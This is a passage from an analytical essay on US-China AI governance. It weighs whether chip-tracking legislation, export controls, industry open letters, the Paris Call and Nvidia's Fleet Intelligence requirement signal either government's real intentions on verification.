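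Daley's argument would lead us to expect roughly this behavior from a leader and a follower, whatever their intentions. The United States is ahead and doesn't want to be held back, while China is behind and has more to gain from shared rules. American reluctance is therefore poor evidence that the United States is expansionist, and China's calls for coordination are poor evidence that China is not. An offer from China to open its own sites to inspection would be more informative.

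### Tracking American chips

Under the most concrete verification proposal in Washington, the United States would impose checks on others. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would require a way to locate exported chips, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said representatives of the chip maker Nvidia had told him privately that the company could meet them.

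On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed the package. It includes the Chip Security Act, along with one bill that would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and another that would restrict chipmaking equipment.

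Chinese officials have treated chip tracking as a threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The agency pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A peaceful Chinese government could have reacted the same way, because a device that reports a chip's location to a rival might also do other things. Chinese officials also had a commercial motive, since China wants to replace American chips with its own.

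If China accepted the trackers anyway, it would mostly be showing that it needed the chips, because the alternative would be to go without them. The bill also fails the test that the INF talks suggested, which was whether the state demanding an inspection would accept the same inspection at home. Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary was that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which excludes chips that stay in the country. Washington would give much better evidence of its intentions if it let Chinese inspectors verify the location of some chips in American data centres.

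Export controls may also make later verification harder. Brundage observed in 2024 that China was trying to separate itself from the global chip supply chain as the United States cut it off. If China succeeds, foreign suppliers will know less about how many chips it has, and its declarations will be harder to check.

### Companies are not states

Several of the boldest commitments in 2026 came from people who can't speak for a government. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Amodo, the signatories include leading figures from all the major developers. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want such tools, but it isn't evidence of whether Washington would let a rival use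 them on American chips.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

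Joining would expose so little that neither country could plausibly cite the risk to its secrets as a reason for staying out. But a government might stay out because it dislikes international rules, as the Trump administration openly does, or because it sees little benefit in such a loose promise. An American company's signature can't replace the government's, since the company can't admit inspectors to military sites and Washington could overrule it.

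Nvidia went further at the end of November, saying it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement may reduce smuggling and show that tracking works at scale. But it is almost useless as a signal of any government's intentions, because Nvidia, under pressure from Congress, is imposing it on customers who want its chips.

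The American government could answer the employees' letter by paying for verification research. A state might do that whether or not its intentions were peaceful, since the money is small and the research commits it to nothing. The American government would take a larger risk by inviting Chinese engineers to help test verification tools on working American chips, with American engineers doing the same in China. Both governments could begin with old chips and models of no military value, then see whether the other was willing to try the same tools on something it cared about.
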